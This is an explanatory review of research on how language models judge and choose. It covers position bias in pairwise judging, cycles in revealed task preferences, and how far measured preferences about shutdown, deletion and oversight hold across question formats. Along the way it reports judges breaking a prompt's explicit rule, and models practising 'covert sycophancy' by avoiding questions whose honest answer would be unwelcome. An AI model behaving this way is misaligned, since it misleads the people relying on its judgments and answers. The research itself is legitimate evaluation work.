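A judge that keeps its verdict after a swap may still be using the wrong content. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, tested this with a grading task in which every pair of responses has a definite correct answer. The responses in each pair differed on up to five pass-or-fail criteria, such as correctness, completeness and brevity. The judge saw a list of which response did better on each criterion, not the responses themselves. One response wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each is better on something, the judge must call the winner undetermined. Under the prompt's rules, the judge could not weight the criteria or count which response passes more of them.

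Six open-weight models, with reasoning turned off, made no mistakes on the 2,855 pairs that had a clear winner or were equal. On the 1,345 pairs with conflicting criteria, they wrongly declared a winner in 9% to 81% of cases. Pan and colleagues then swapped the two responses. They call content-decided pairs "candidate-consistent" and position-decided pairs "position-locked". Since the models could also decline to pick a winner, other outcomes were possible:

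| Model | Content-decided | Position-decided | Winner in one order only | No winner in either order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 176 | 766 | 319 | 84 |
| Phi-4-14B | 165 | 0 | 272 | 908 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 102 | 0 | 82 | 1,161 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 78 | 396 | 799 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 62 | 11 | 335 | 937 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0 | 0 | 248 | 1,097 |

In all 577 content-decided cases, the model picked the response that was better on more criteria, a rule the prompt had banned. When the criteria were evenly split, no model picked the same response in both orders, and every declared winner was the response listed first. Mistral-Small-24B declared a winner only when the response that was better on more criteria also came first, so it has no content-decided pairs even though both content and position affected its answers.

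A transitivity test would not reveal the mistake, because counting the criteria that a response passes gives it a score from 0 to 5, and choices based on a score form a ranking. Suppose response A passes criteria 1 and 2, B passes only criterion 1, and C passes only criterion 3. Under the correct rule, A beats B, but the winner is undetermined between A and C and between B and C. If a researcher records "undetermined" as a tie, the result is one of the 14 patterns that Xu and colleagues count as non-transitive. A judge that follows the instructions would then appear less consistent than one that ignores them.

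Turning on reasoning nearly eliminated these violations. Three models then declared an unsupported winner in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol made no such mistakes on 400 conflicting presentations when it read the responses themselves and had the explicit rule. When the rubric left the trade-offs open, it picked a winner in 176 of the 400, and in 119 of those it didn't state the assumption it used to settle the conflict.

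Following the rule exactly doesn't guarantee agreement with people either. Pan and colleagues removed the language model and applied the same rule to human ratings of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. The rule picked the wrong response in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons when it used ratings from the person whose overall preference it was predicting, and in 28.8% when it used the average ratings of three other people. Such differences between people may partly explain why each judge disagreed with the recorded human choice about 31% of the time in Jahan and colleagues' data.

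## Twenty models choose tasks and then do them

Wang and colleagues made each model do the task it picked, so its choice had consequences. A judge model, by contrast, faces no consequences for picking the wrong essay, and a model that prefers a kayak to a horse receives neither. Economists call preferences shown through choices like these revealed preferences, as opposed to stated preferences. The researchers tested 20 models from ten developers, ranging from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

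In every trial, the model saw two options, wrote "A" or "B" on the first line and then started the task it had chosen. One experiment offered a short and a long version of the same job, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures. Another offered two questions, mostly from Quora. The third offered two professional assignments from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of work tasks from 44 occupations. To save money, Wang and colleagues cut off the professional work after 300 tokens, or a couple of hundred words, without telling the models beforehand.

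The 200 questions fell into ten categories of 20, and the 180 professional tasks into nine economic sectors of 20. Wang and colleagues paired each question with one from every other category, which made 900 pairs, and paired the professional tasks across sectors in the same way, which made 720. Each model received each pair once, in random order. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model with a position term.

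### Position bias in Elo points

They report both preferences and position biases in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. An Elo gap is a Bradley–Terry gap multiplied by 400/ln 10, or about 174, so it converts to odds as follows:

odds = 10^(Elo gap / 400)

A gap of 200 points means odds of about 3 to 1, or a 76% chance of winning. At 400 points the odds are 10 to 1, and at 600 they are about 32 to 1, or a 97% chance.

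Llama 3.3 70B had the largest position bias, 964 points on the professional tasks. At that level, the model would choose the first of two equally attractive tasks about 257 times for every time it chose the second (10^(964/400) ≈ 257). A task shown second would have to be 964 points better to have an even chance, while the gap between a model's favourite and least favourite categories of question was typically a little over 600 points.

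The table shows eight of the 20 models. Positive numbers mean a pull towards the first option and negative numbers a pull towards the second. The odds are in brackets.

| Model | Reasons before answering | Questions | Professional tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 483 (16 to 1) | 964 (257 to 1) |
| Mistral Large | no | −244 (4 to 1) | 716 (62 to 1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | no | −263 (5 to 1) | −639 (40 to 1) |
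| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no | −284 (5 to 1) | 196 (3 to 1) |
| gpt-oss-120b | yes | 95 (1.7 to 1) | 346 (7 to 1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | yes | −162 (2.5 to 1) | 34 (1.2 to 1) |
| GPT-5.4 | sometimes | −62 (1.4 to 1) | −78 (1.6 to 1) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | yes | −64 (1.4 to 1) | 16 (1.1 to 1) |

Mistral Large favoured whichever question came second but whichever professional task came first, so a bias measured in one experiment can't be used to correct the results of another. The biases were often larger on professional tasks, and Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the descriptions are longer.

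Models that reason before answering had smaller biases. Ignoring direction, their biases averaged 94 points on the questions and 101 on the professional tasks, compared with 230 and 417 for models that answered directly. The reasoning models were also more capable on the whole, but capability doesn't seem to explain all of the difference. Grok 4.1 and DeepSeek R1 reason and had smaller biases than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered directly, although Sonnet scores far higher on the study's capability index. But reasoning usually increased the bias in Buchanan and Foster's tests, which compared each model with and without reasoning. Wang and colleagues compared different models, so their averages can't show how reasoning affects any one model.

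### Why strength leaves position out and cycles include it

Wang and colleagues summarise each model's preferences with two numbers. The first, strength, is the average distance between 50% and the model's probability of choosing one option over another. They calculate it from the fitted scores without the position term. Otherwise, a model with Llama's 964-point position bias but no preferences would choose whichever option came first 99.6% of the time, and would appear to have very strong preferences.

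The cycle rate comes from the raw choices because the fitted scores always form a ranking, which can't contain cycles. The rate therefore includes position bias. Removing this bias would have required a different experiment that presented each pair in both orders.

The two measures can diverge considerably. Suppose a model scores three tasks at 400, 200 and 0 points and has no position bias. If it answers each pair once, noise alone produces a cycle 10.5% of the time. Adding a 400-point bias towards the first option leaves the preferences and their strength unchanged. But because the options appear in random order, the bias makes answers to different pairs disagree more often, and the cycle rate doubles to 21%.

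Removing the position term doesn't fully protect the strength measure from position bias either. If a model almost always takes the first option, its choices reveal almost nothing about its preferences. The fitting procedure includes a small penalty on extreme scores, which pulls the scores together when the data contain so little information. A strongly biased model will therefore tend to look indifferent, whatever it would have chosen without the bias.

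### How much of the capability trend survives

Wang and colleagues measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, on which these models scored from 12 to 57. On the questions, the logarithm of the cycle rate fell as the index rose, with a correlation of −0.67. Six other measures, including scores on a hard science exam and the models' release dates, gave correlations between −0.64 and −0.82. Strength rose with capability, with a correlation of 0.51 on the questions and 0.55 on the professional tasks.

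They then dropped every model with a position bias of 200 points or more:

| | Models left | Correlation of cycle rate with capability | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 14 | −0.60 | 0.02 |
| Professional tasks | 13 | −0.25 | 0.42 |

On the questions, most of the trend holds, but it is less secure than it appears from the correlation of −0.60. The rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, fell from −0.65 to −0.43 and was no longer significant. All six models that dropped out answered without reasoning, so the remaining models are mostly reasoning models. The only two at the bottom of the capability range are Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

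On the professional tasks, the trend could be real or entirely due to position. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that weak models with strong position biases and many cycles may have inflated it. But with 13 models, a correlation of −0.25 is compatible with a true value from about −0.7 to 0.35. The dropped models were also mostly weak, so removing them narrowed the range of capability, which tends to shrink any correlation.

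The filtered results cover only cycles. Five of the seven models that dropped out of the professional-task comparison score below 25 on the index. If their position biases made them look indifferent, part of the rise in strength on those tasks may also come from position bias.

### Are cycles caused by position incoherent?

Wang and colleagues consider the unfiltered trend more representative. They think it shouldn't matter whether a cycle comes from position bias or inconsistent values, because the choices are incoherent either way. Whether they are right depends on what the cycle rate is meant to measure.

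They are right if the question is whether someone could exploit the model. Their reasons for studying preferences include Dutch books, which are exploitative series of deals such as the money pump. Suppose an agent values tickets X and Y equally but has a 400-point pull towards whichever option is listed first. It holds X, and a seller offers it a choice between Y for a small fee, listed first, and keeping X. It will probably pay for Y, since the odds are about 10 to 1. The seller then lists X first and charges another fee to swap back. If the agent accepts again, it ends up with its original ticket and less money.

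This exploit works with only two tickets, so an agent could be exploitable even if its choices in an experiment contained no three-way cycles. The seller also decides the order, while the experiment randomised it. For the earlier chooser with the 1.5-point bonus, an unfavourable order produced four times as many cycles as a random one. The raw cycle rate is relevant to security, but it underestimates the risk.

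Whether a cycle shows that the model values the tasks inconsistently depends on what caused it. The model in the example above ranks the three tasks the same way whether its cycle rate is 10.5% or 21%. Asking again with the options swapped would distinguish position bias from inconsistent values, because a cycle caused by position tends to break up, while one caused by values should persist. A developer could largely neutralise a position bias by averaging over both orders, but that wouldn't help a model that really prefers explaining to debugging, debugging to translating, and translating to explaining.

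The distinction also affects the claim that these results confirm the trend in Utility Engineering. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, which largely cancelled out position bias before they measured consistency. Wang and colleagues used one answer per pair, with the options in one random order, so their cycle rate combines position bias, random variation and any real inconsistency. Both teams found that cycle rates fall as models improve, but their rates measure slightly different things.

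### Evidence that the models respond to content

The experiment on tedious work gives the best evidence on whether the models respond to what the tasks involve, since the cycle rate reveals little about this. Wang and colleagues chose three tedious jobs (converting temperatures, converting numbers to Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically) and three creative ones (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms). Each trial offered a choice between a number of items and twice that number, and each model went through 900 trials.

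For each job, the researchers estimated how often the model chose the shorter version at each output length, then averaged these rates over a range of lengths. They subtracted the average for the creative jobs from the average for the tedious ones. The difference would be zero for a model that chose only by position, because it would pick the shorter version half the time for both kinds of job. It would also be zero for a model that only preferred to write less, because the comparison holds length constant.

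The models usually chose the shorter version more often when the job was tedious, and the difference grew with capability. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason and 0.58 among the nine that never do, though the latter was not statistically significant. Very little besides the kind of work could produce this pattern, but it's less clear that tedium is the reason. The prompt told the models not to show their working, and sorting 160 words offers many more chances for mistakes than sorting 80, while an extra metaphor can't be wrong in the same way. A model that avoided likely errors would also choose the shorter list.

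The questions give a broader picture of what the models liked. Wang and colleagues labelled 514 questions on 15 features, such as how grammatical a question was or how sophisticated the person asking seemed. They then estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others constant, again with a position term. These are the effects of four features, averaged over the models:

| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of being picked over an otherwise equal question |
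|---|---|---|
| Answer could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |
| High risk of harm | −120 | 33% |
| Honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Obscene | −463 | 7% |

All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy", because the model doesn't answer and so avoids disappointing the user.

The labels are the weakest part of this analysis because the 20 models supplied them. The models' average agreement was 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, ranging from 0.82 for obscenity to 0.30 for ambiguity. About 94% of the obscenity labels were "none", so the obscenity effect, the largest in the table, depends on a small number of questions.

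Wang and colleagues also estimated the effects using each model's own labels to explain its choices. These estimates had a correlation of 0.64 with those based on labels decided by a vote of all 20 models, and the two sets differed most for obscene questions and unwelcome truths. The researchers think this strengthens their finding, because a model avoids a question it considers obscene even when other models disagree. But a model that dislikes a question for some other reason could also be quicker to label it obscene. This possibility can't easily explain why the effects keep their direction under the majority labels, so it mainly casts doubt on their size.

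Nearly every model's favourite category was "leisure". To create its questions, the researchers asked the models to write about anything they liked, then had Llama 3.3 70B invent a casual Quora-style question that each essay might answer. An essay about fungi, for example, became a question about what makes fungi so special. People wrote the questions in the other nine categories. Laurito and colleagues found that models tend to prefer model-written text, so the models may have favoured the leisure questions partly because a model wrote them. Including model-written questions on the less popular subjects would have helped to separate this effect from a preference for the leisure subjects themselves.

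Agreement between models is further evidence that content matters. Wang and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between the preferences of each pair of models. The median was 0.79 for question categories and 0.63 for individual questions. For professional tasks, it was 0.53 for sectors and 0.46 for individual tasks. Most models liked professional, scientific and technical work and avoided real estate. Position can't explain the agreement, because the order was random and the models had different position biases.

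Shared preferences could still come from something other than a task's subject. The descriptions of real estate tasks may be longer or less clear, for example, and the researchers note that any feature correlated with a label could be the real cause. They presented everything in English and didn't reword the tasks, so the results rule out position as the cause more firmly than they rule out wording.

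### Task preferences in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic also measures task preferences and publishes the results in its system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two tests. In the first, Anthropic wrote families of tasks that vary in a single respect, such as difficulty, harmfulness or stakes, and measured how often the model chose each task over a fixed set of reference tasks. In the second, it ran a 50-round tournament of pairwise choices among 3,640 realistic tasks and fitted Elo ratings to the results.

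Varying one feature at a time avoids much of the labelling problem, because the researchers decide how harmful or difficult each task is before the model sees it. Mythos 5.1 preferred less harmful tasks, as every earlier Claude model had. It also preferred inventing something to reproducing existing knowledge, and it preferred high-stakes tasks more than Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 5 did. Anthropic cautions that factors such as tone and the model's awareness of being tested may affect its welfare results, and that it can't yet separate these influences. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found few surprises in the welfare assessment of the newer Claude Mythos 5.2.

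Anthropic doesn't mention the order of the options when describing either test, and reports neither a position term nor a cycle rate. Position bias matters here mainly when comparing models. Suppose a model's rating of tasks rises from 174 points below the reference task to 174 points above it as the tasks become more creative. Without position bias, the model would pick the least creative tasks 27% of the time and the most creative 73% of the time, a rise of 46 percentage points. With a 350-point bias, the same preference would produce a rise of only about 22 percentage points, whether the reference task always came second or the order was random. The model would therefore seem to like creative work about half as much as it does.

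Position bias has varied enough among Claude models to matter. On Wang and colleagues' professional tasks, it was 639 points for Sonnet 4.5 and 34 points for Opus 4.6, although only Opus reasoned before answering. A constant position bias flattens such a curve but can't reverse it, so it doesn't undermine Anthropic's finding that every model avoids harmful tasks. Anthropic's finding that high stakes affect Mythos 5.1's choices more than Opus 5's is less secure, because a difference in position bias could produce part of that gap.

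## Cycles that remain after position is controlled

Some cycles remain when researchers ask about every pair in both orders, and random noise doesn't seem to explain them either. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young argue that such cycles can arise because a model's answers come from several rankings, each internally consistent.

They gave seven open-weight models four tasks with 50 items each. Two tasks have correct answers and ask which US city has more people and which radioactive isotope has the longer half-life. The other two ask which joke is funnier and which of two pedestrians a self-driving car should sacrifice. The pedestrians come from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment that put such dilemmas to the public. The models saw all 1,225 pairs of items in each task, in both orders and four wordings, with random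 letters as labels, and answered repeatedly in each condition.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B produced a cycle in the Moral Machine task. It tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

### A test for any single ranking

One noisy ranking can also produce cycles, so Chawla and colleagues tested whether a single set of scores could have produced each model's choice probabilities. If the noise is the same for every item, the choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. The test has four steps:

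1. Rank the 50 items by the average share of comparisons each one wins.
2. For every triple x, y, z in that order, measure how far P(x, z) falls short of the greater of P(x, y) and P(y, z), which strong stochastic transitivity requires it to match. If P(x, y) is 70%, P(y, z) is 80% and P(x, z) is 60%, the shortfall is 20 points. Average this over all 19,600 triples.
3. Fit a curve that predicts each pair's result from the gap between the two items' averages. It can have any shape, as long as a wider gap never makes the higher item less likely to win.
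4. Simulate 1,000 sets of answers from this curve, and count how often their average shortfall is as large as the model's.

The simulation is necessary because even a chooser with one ranking will show some shortfall by chance when it answers a limited number of times.

The researchers pooled all the answers and rejected the hypothesis of a single ranking for nearly every model and task. They repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order and report p-values below 0.01 throughout, though their appendix gives p-values of 0.05 or less in every condition and 0.001 in most. The size of the effect varies widely. On the Moral Machine, the typical shortfall exceeded the simulated one by 9.2 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B and 2.6 for GPT-OSS 20B. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the excess was only 0.02 points.

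Fixing the order doesn't remove position bias. The earlier chooser with the 1.5-point bonus produced the most cycles in a fixed order, with the worse option always first. The pooled test is a better check on position. If the bonus is the same for every pair, the average over both orders still rises steadily with the gap in scores, which the fitted curve allows. But pooling also mixes the four wordings, so neither test rules out both position and wording as explanations. A bonus that changes with the quality of the options, like the one Yin and colleagues found, could still produce cycles in both tests.

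The labels could also cause these cycles. In the published procedure, the researchers drew two letters for each pair and used them in all of that pair's prompts. If a model favours certain letters, that bias would shift the pair's results in the same direction in every condition, which could look like a violation of transitivity.

The test also rejects only single rankings with the same noise for every item, not all single rankings. The result therefore doesn't refute Utility Engineering's model, which allowed a separate variance for each outcome. But unequal noise of that kind can't produce a cycle in the majority choices, so it can't explain the cycle among the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

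### How consistent rankings add up to a cycle

The explanation that Chawla and colleagues prefer comes from the theory of voting. In 1785, Condorcet showed that voters with orderly preferences can produce a cycle as a group. The smallest example has three voters and three options:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | y | z |
| 2 | y | z | x |
| 3 | z | x | y |

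Voters 1 and 3 prefer x to y, voters 1 and 2 prefer y to z, and voters 2 and 3 prefer z to x. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, although no voter has cyclic preferences. The same arithmetic applies to the professor whose favourite meeting place depended on the weekday. On this account, a language model also draws one of several rankings each time it answers.

The three rankings can produce a cycle with unequal shares. With shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, x beats y 65% of the time, y beats z 75% of the time and z beats x 60% of the time. A cycle occurs whenever each ranking has a share below one half.

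Any ranking agrees with at most two of the three steps around the circle, so the three probabilities in such a cycle can't add up to more than 200%. If a model sacrificed the old woman rather than the athlete 90% of the time, the other two probabilities could total at most 110%. No mixture of rankings could produce a cycle with 80% at every step. The 200% limit is another form of the triangle inequality of Regenwetter and colleagues.

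To fit such a mixture, Chawla and colleagues extend the Bradley–Terry model:

P(x, y) = Σₖ πₖ [ αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θₓₖ − θᵧₖ) ]

Each ranking k has its own scores θ and a share πₖ of the answers. With probability αₖ the model flips a coin, which allows for cases where it declines to take a side. Otherwise it follows the scores. The fit allows up to five rankings. The researchers think the rankings could come from training on text by millions of authors with incompatible values, followed by feedback from many annotators. They call this a "parliament of thoughts", but claim only that the choices look as if several rankings had produced them.

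### How many rankings the fits find

They summarise each fit by its effective number of rankings, exp(−Σ π log π). Two equally common rankings give 2, while two with shares of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. The number depends only on the shares, so two nearly identical rankings give the same value as two opposite ones with the same shares. The table lists it beside the excess shortfall from the transitivity test, in percentage points.

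| Model | Task | Excess shortfall | Effective number of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | half-lives | 7.7 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | half-lives | 4.1 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Moral Machine | 3.3 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Moral Machine | 8.6 | 1.93 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | jokes | 1.2 | 2.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Moral Machine | 2.6 | 3.86 |
| OLMo 3 7B | city populations | 6.3 | 4.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | Moral Machine | 7.8 | 4.89 |

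The two measures don't rise and fall together. A fit with one ranking always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so it can't account for violations, and the mixture leaves some large ones unexplained, such as OLMo's on half-lives. The excesses were calculated from separate conditions and the fits from pooled answers, but the pooled test also rejected a single ranking in nearly all cases.

When a fit finds several rankings, the differences between them can help explain why. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two rankings that together make up 41% of its answers, but 41st in its most common ranking. Position can't easily explain an error about one city, so the model was responding to content, but a persistent mistake about Denver is hardly a competing value. For the public's Moral Machine answers, the fit found one ranking with a 59% share that favors children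 and pregnant women, and another with a 26% share that favors lawful, high-status people. A mixture is expected there because different people gave the answers.

Better prediction is the main evidence for the mixture. Chawla and colleagues fitted the models to all the answers about four-fifths of the pairs, predicted the answers about the remaining fifth, and repeated this for each fifth. In most cases, the mixture predicted as well as or better than the single-ranking models. The gains were largest on half-lives and the Moral Machine, and small or absent on jokes and city populations. They attribute the small gains to fits with close to one ranking, but five of the seven language models had more than one effective ranking on jokes, so extra rankings evidently don't guarantee better predictions. A mixture can also predict better because its curve is more flexible than Bradley–Terry's, even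 if the underlying rankings agree.

The highest counts are the least reliable. On data generated from known mixtures, the method recovered the scores almost perfectly with one ranking but less accurately with five, mainly for the rarer rankings. It also performed poorly when coin flips dominated or when many rankings were similar. Four of the 28 fits to language models converged poorly, including OLMo's on jokes and Qwen 2.5 14B's on the Moral Machine.

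Pairwise choices also don't fully determine which rankings produced them. If every pair among x, y and z splits 50–50, the answers could come from an equal mix of the rankings x-y-z and z-y-x, an equal mix of y-x-z and z-x-y, or random choice. The fitting method's assumptions favor some of these explanations over others, so the recovered rankings need independent evidence. Chawla and colleagues suggest looking for it in the models' written reasoning or internal activations.

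### Other explanations for a cycle

A model could also compare options on several dimensions and weigh them differently from pair to pair, as Tversky expected his students to do with prizes and odds. In the Moral Machine triple, GPT-OSS might choose the executive over the athlete because of status, the old woman over the executive because of sex, and the athlete over the old woman because of youth. These choices would form a cycle even if nothing about the model changed between them. Bradley–Terry scores can't represent such cycles, but *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the General Preference Model as a way to capture them.

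Asking all three questions in one conversation might separate the two explanations. If the model drew one ranking and kept it, its three answers would be consistent, whereas a model that chooses on many dimensions would still cycle. Chawla and colleagues asked every question separately, so their data can't show whether this happens. The test would be imperfect because a model that sees its earlier answers might adjust the later ones to match.

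Correlated noise can also violate strong stochastic transitivity, even when the average scores form one ranking. Imagine two jokes about lawyers and one about cows, with average scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0. The model's taste for lawyer jokes varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 1, and each joke's score also varies separately with a standard deviation of 0.1. The better lawyer joke beats the other 98% of the time, because the shared variation cancels out. The weaker lawyer joke beats the cow joke 62% of the time, and the better one beats it 72% of the time, 26 points below the 98% that strong stochastic transitivity requires. As Regenwetter and colleagues point out, normally distributed scores always satisfy the weak version, so this kind of noise can't produce a majority cycle. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate correlated noise from multiple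 rankings.

Improving one option tests the mixture explanation more strictly. If every ranking puts an improved version of A above the original, the improved version must beat any third option B at least as often as the original does. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) checked this with 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote weaker and stronger versions of each outcome to make a series of seven, and the study kept only the series that GPT-5.5 sorted in the intended order. Each tested model compared every version with 30 other outcomes, ten times in each presentation order. A series passed if the win rate never fell as the outcome improved.

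| Model | Series passed without reasoning | Series passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Neither a constant position bonus nor a mixture of rankings that all favour the improved version can produce these failures. The failures suggest that the models sometimes evaluate the same outcome inconsistently, and that reasoning reduces this inconsistency. But the measure is strict, because one changed answer out of 20 can make a whole series fail. A fall from 90% to 85% isn't a cycle, since the outcome still usually wins. Some failures may occur because the models disagree with GPT-5.5 about which version is better.

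### When a mixture counts as transitive

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, reached a more favourable conclusion about ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. They used five sets of five gambles, three of them based on Tversky's, and wrote the odds and prizes in six formats. They presented every pair to each version in both orders with ten random seeds, for 60,000 choices in total.

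They tested two descriptions of transitive choice: weak stochastic transitivity and a mixture in which each answer can come from a different ranking. For each, they calculated a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the observed choices are under that description than under one that allows any choice probabilities. They counted a value below 0.316 as substantial evidence against transitivity. Only 11 of the 600 Bayes factors fell below it, ten for the mixture and one for weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from chat or instruct versions, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct. The mixture was generally the best description for nine of the ten versions.

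Much of the apparent disagreement comes from different definitions of transitivity. Condorcet's three voters would fail Chawla and colleagues' test because no single ranking fits them, but they would pass Song and colleagues' mixture test. The mixture is also broad enough to include a single noisy Bradley–Terry ranking, so its success with Llama doesn't show that these models have several rankings.

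It doesn't show that they read the gambles either. Song and colleagues pooled the two orders before testing, so a program that always picked the first gamble would split 10–10 on every pair. An even split lies well inside the region the mixture allows, which covers only 5% of all possible choice probabilities. The mixture's Bayes factor would therefore be close to 20, its maximum, while that for weak stochastic transitivity would be about 1. The mixture would look like the best description, as it consistently did for the base versions of Llama. Their test was also less sensitive, with ten pairs of gambles per set against 1,225 pairs per task.

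Wasson and colleagues, including Song, applied similar tests to newer models and kept the two orders apart. They paired violations of seven moral principles, such as fairness and loyalty, at six levels of severity. Testing five models in both orders at each level gave 60 sets of choices. The choices satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, and so were consistent with a single ranking, in 36 sets, but a mixture of rankings fitted only 13. A mixture can fail to fit choices that are consistent with a single ranking, such as those of the second professor, whose 90%, 90% and 70% satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but not the triangle inequality. Wasson and colleagues also read the probabilities directly, which leaves little room for small departures, whereas Chawla and colleagues asked only whether the mixture predicts better.

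Swapping the order changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over severity and order, the averages for four of the five models fitted a mixture. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average passed the mixture test even though all 12 of its separate sets had failed. An average of mixtures is always a mixture, so averaging can hide failures in the separate sets but can't produce a failure when every set fits.

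Chawla and colleagues fitted their rankings to answers pooled over four wordings and two orders. Some of the rankings they found may therefore appear only with particular wordings or orders. Fitting the mixture of rankings separately for each wording and order would show how many rankings a model uses when the prompt stays the same.

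## The same outcomes asked through five question formats

Nearly all the rankings discussed so far came from forced choices. Researchers tested them by changing the order, labels or wording, but not the kind of question. A ranking that reflects the model's own preferences should also hold under a different kind of question, such as how many points the model would give up to avoid each outcome. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, put the same 15 outcomes to the same eight models in five formats, five times each, collecting 11,400 answers. The outcomes all concerned the model's own situation, such as shutdown, deletion of its weights (the numbers that make up the model), human oversight, criticism and repetitive work.

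| Format | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Picks one of two outcomes | Thurstonian utility |
| Self-prediction | Predicts which of two outcomes it would pick | Thurstonian utility |
| Numbered ramp | Decides whether to take points that come with the outcome, at strengths given as numbers | Strength at which it stops taking the points |
| Verbal ramp | The same, with strengths described in words | Strength at which it stops taking the points |
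| Exchange rate | States how much of one outcome equals another | Logarithm of the rate |

### How much survives a change of format

Hung analysed the scores with generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 to work out how much a test result depends on the particular test. The method divides the variation in the scores among its possible sources. If GPT-5.6 accepts human oversight more readily than Gemini 3.1 Pro in all five formats, that counts as a difference between the models. The difference is instead attributed to the combination of model, format and outcome if GPT-5.6 accepts oversight more readily in forced choices but less readily on the ramps.

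The five kinds of score have different units, so Hung first rescaled each model's scores in each format to the same average and spread. The remaining variation came from these sources:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Order of outcomes common to all models and formats | 17.9% |
| Order that a format produces in all models alike | 29.7% |
| A model's own departures from the others, the same in every format | 2.7% |
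| A model's own departures from the others, different in each format | 18.6% |
| Differences between repeats | 31.1% |

A model's differences from the others make up 21.3% of the total, with 2.7% consistent across formats and 18.6% dependent on the format. The format-dependent part is 87.6% of those differences, calculated from unrounded figures. Some dependence would appear by chance even if all the formats measured the same thing. Hung simulated 200 studies under that assumption and found a share of 28% on average and 44% at most, so chance doesn't explain the result.

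The generalisability coefficient estimates how much of a model's distinctive profile would reappear with new formats and new repeats:

G = M / (M + F/k + E/(k × r))

M is the model-specific variation that all formats share (0.0279), F is the model-specific variation that changes with the format (0.1963), and E is the variation between repeats (0.3279). With the study's k = 5 formats and r = 5 repeats, the coefficient is 0.348. With a single question in a single format, it is 0.051. Repeating one format indefinitely can't raise it above 0.124, because repeats don't reduce F. By this formula, it takes about 38 formats to reach 0.80, a conventional standard for decisions about individual cases.

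These numbers measure only how models differ from one another. Each model's ranking also reflects an order that all models share, which stays the same when the format changes. This shared order and the stable part specific to the model together account for 20.6% of the variation, while 48.3% changes with the format. So roughly 30% of the repeatable variation in one model's ranking should carry over to another format. That is higher than the 12.4% implied by Hung's headline figure, but still low.

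The average also hides large differences between pairs of formats. When Hung averaged the scores over the models, forced choice and self-prediction gave almost identical rankings, with a correlation of 0.99, and the two ramps correlated at 0.86. But forced choice correlated at only 0.01 with the numbered ramp and −0.29 with the verbal one. Hung had to write new wording for the favourable end of the verbal ramp, and acknowledges that a mistake there could have produced the negative value.

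The coefficient varied widely between outcomes. It was 0.894 for models' differences over human oversight and 0.769 for those over criticism, but zero for weight deletion, memory across conversations, reduced computing power and the freedom to leave a distressing conversation. A zero doesn't show that the models are indifferent, because if all of them disliked deletion equally, there would be no difference between them to detect.

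### How far to trust the 87.6%

Hung carried out the study alone during a research sprint, an event for short projects, and it has some weaknesses typical of such work. The method needs a score for every combination, and three models returned too few. Hermes 3.1 reached the answer-length limit in 32% of its responses. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18% of the questions, and all its scored answers in the exchange-rate format were exactly zero. The main analysis excludes both models, along with Llama 3.1 70B. The result therefore covers five models and leaves out Claude, whose developer publishes the most about model preferences.

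Rescaling the scores could also exaggerate the effect of format. Gemini, too, answered zero to 96% of the exchange-rate questions, but it stayed in the analysis. Once Hung gave every set of scores the same spread, Gemini's few other answers could look like strong preferences. Each format had only one wording, so the study can't separate the effect of the format from the effect of its wording.

The main result holds when any one format or model is left out, with the share that depends on format staying between 78% and 93%. The figure of 38 formats is much less certain because it depends on M, a small quantity estimated from only five models. If M were twice as large, 19 formats would be enough. The calculation also treats the five formats as a random sample of possible formats, although two of them are nearly the same question.

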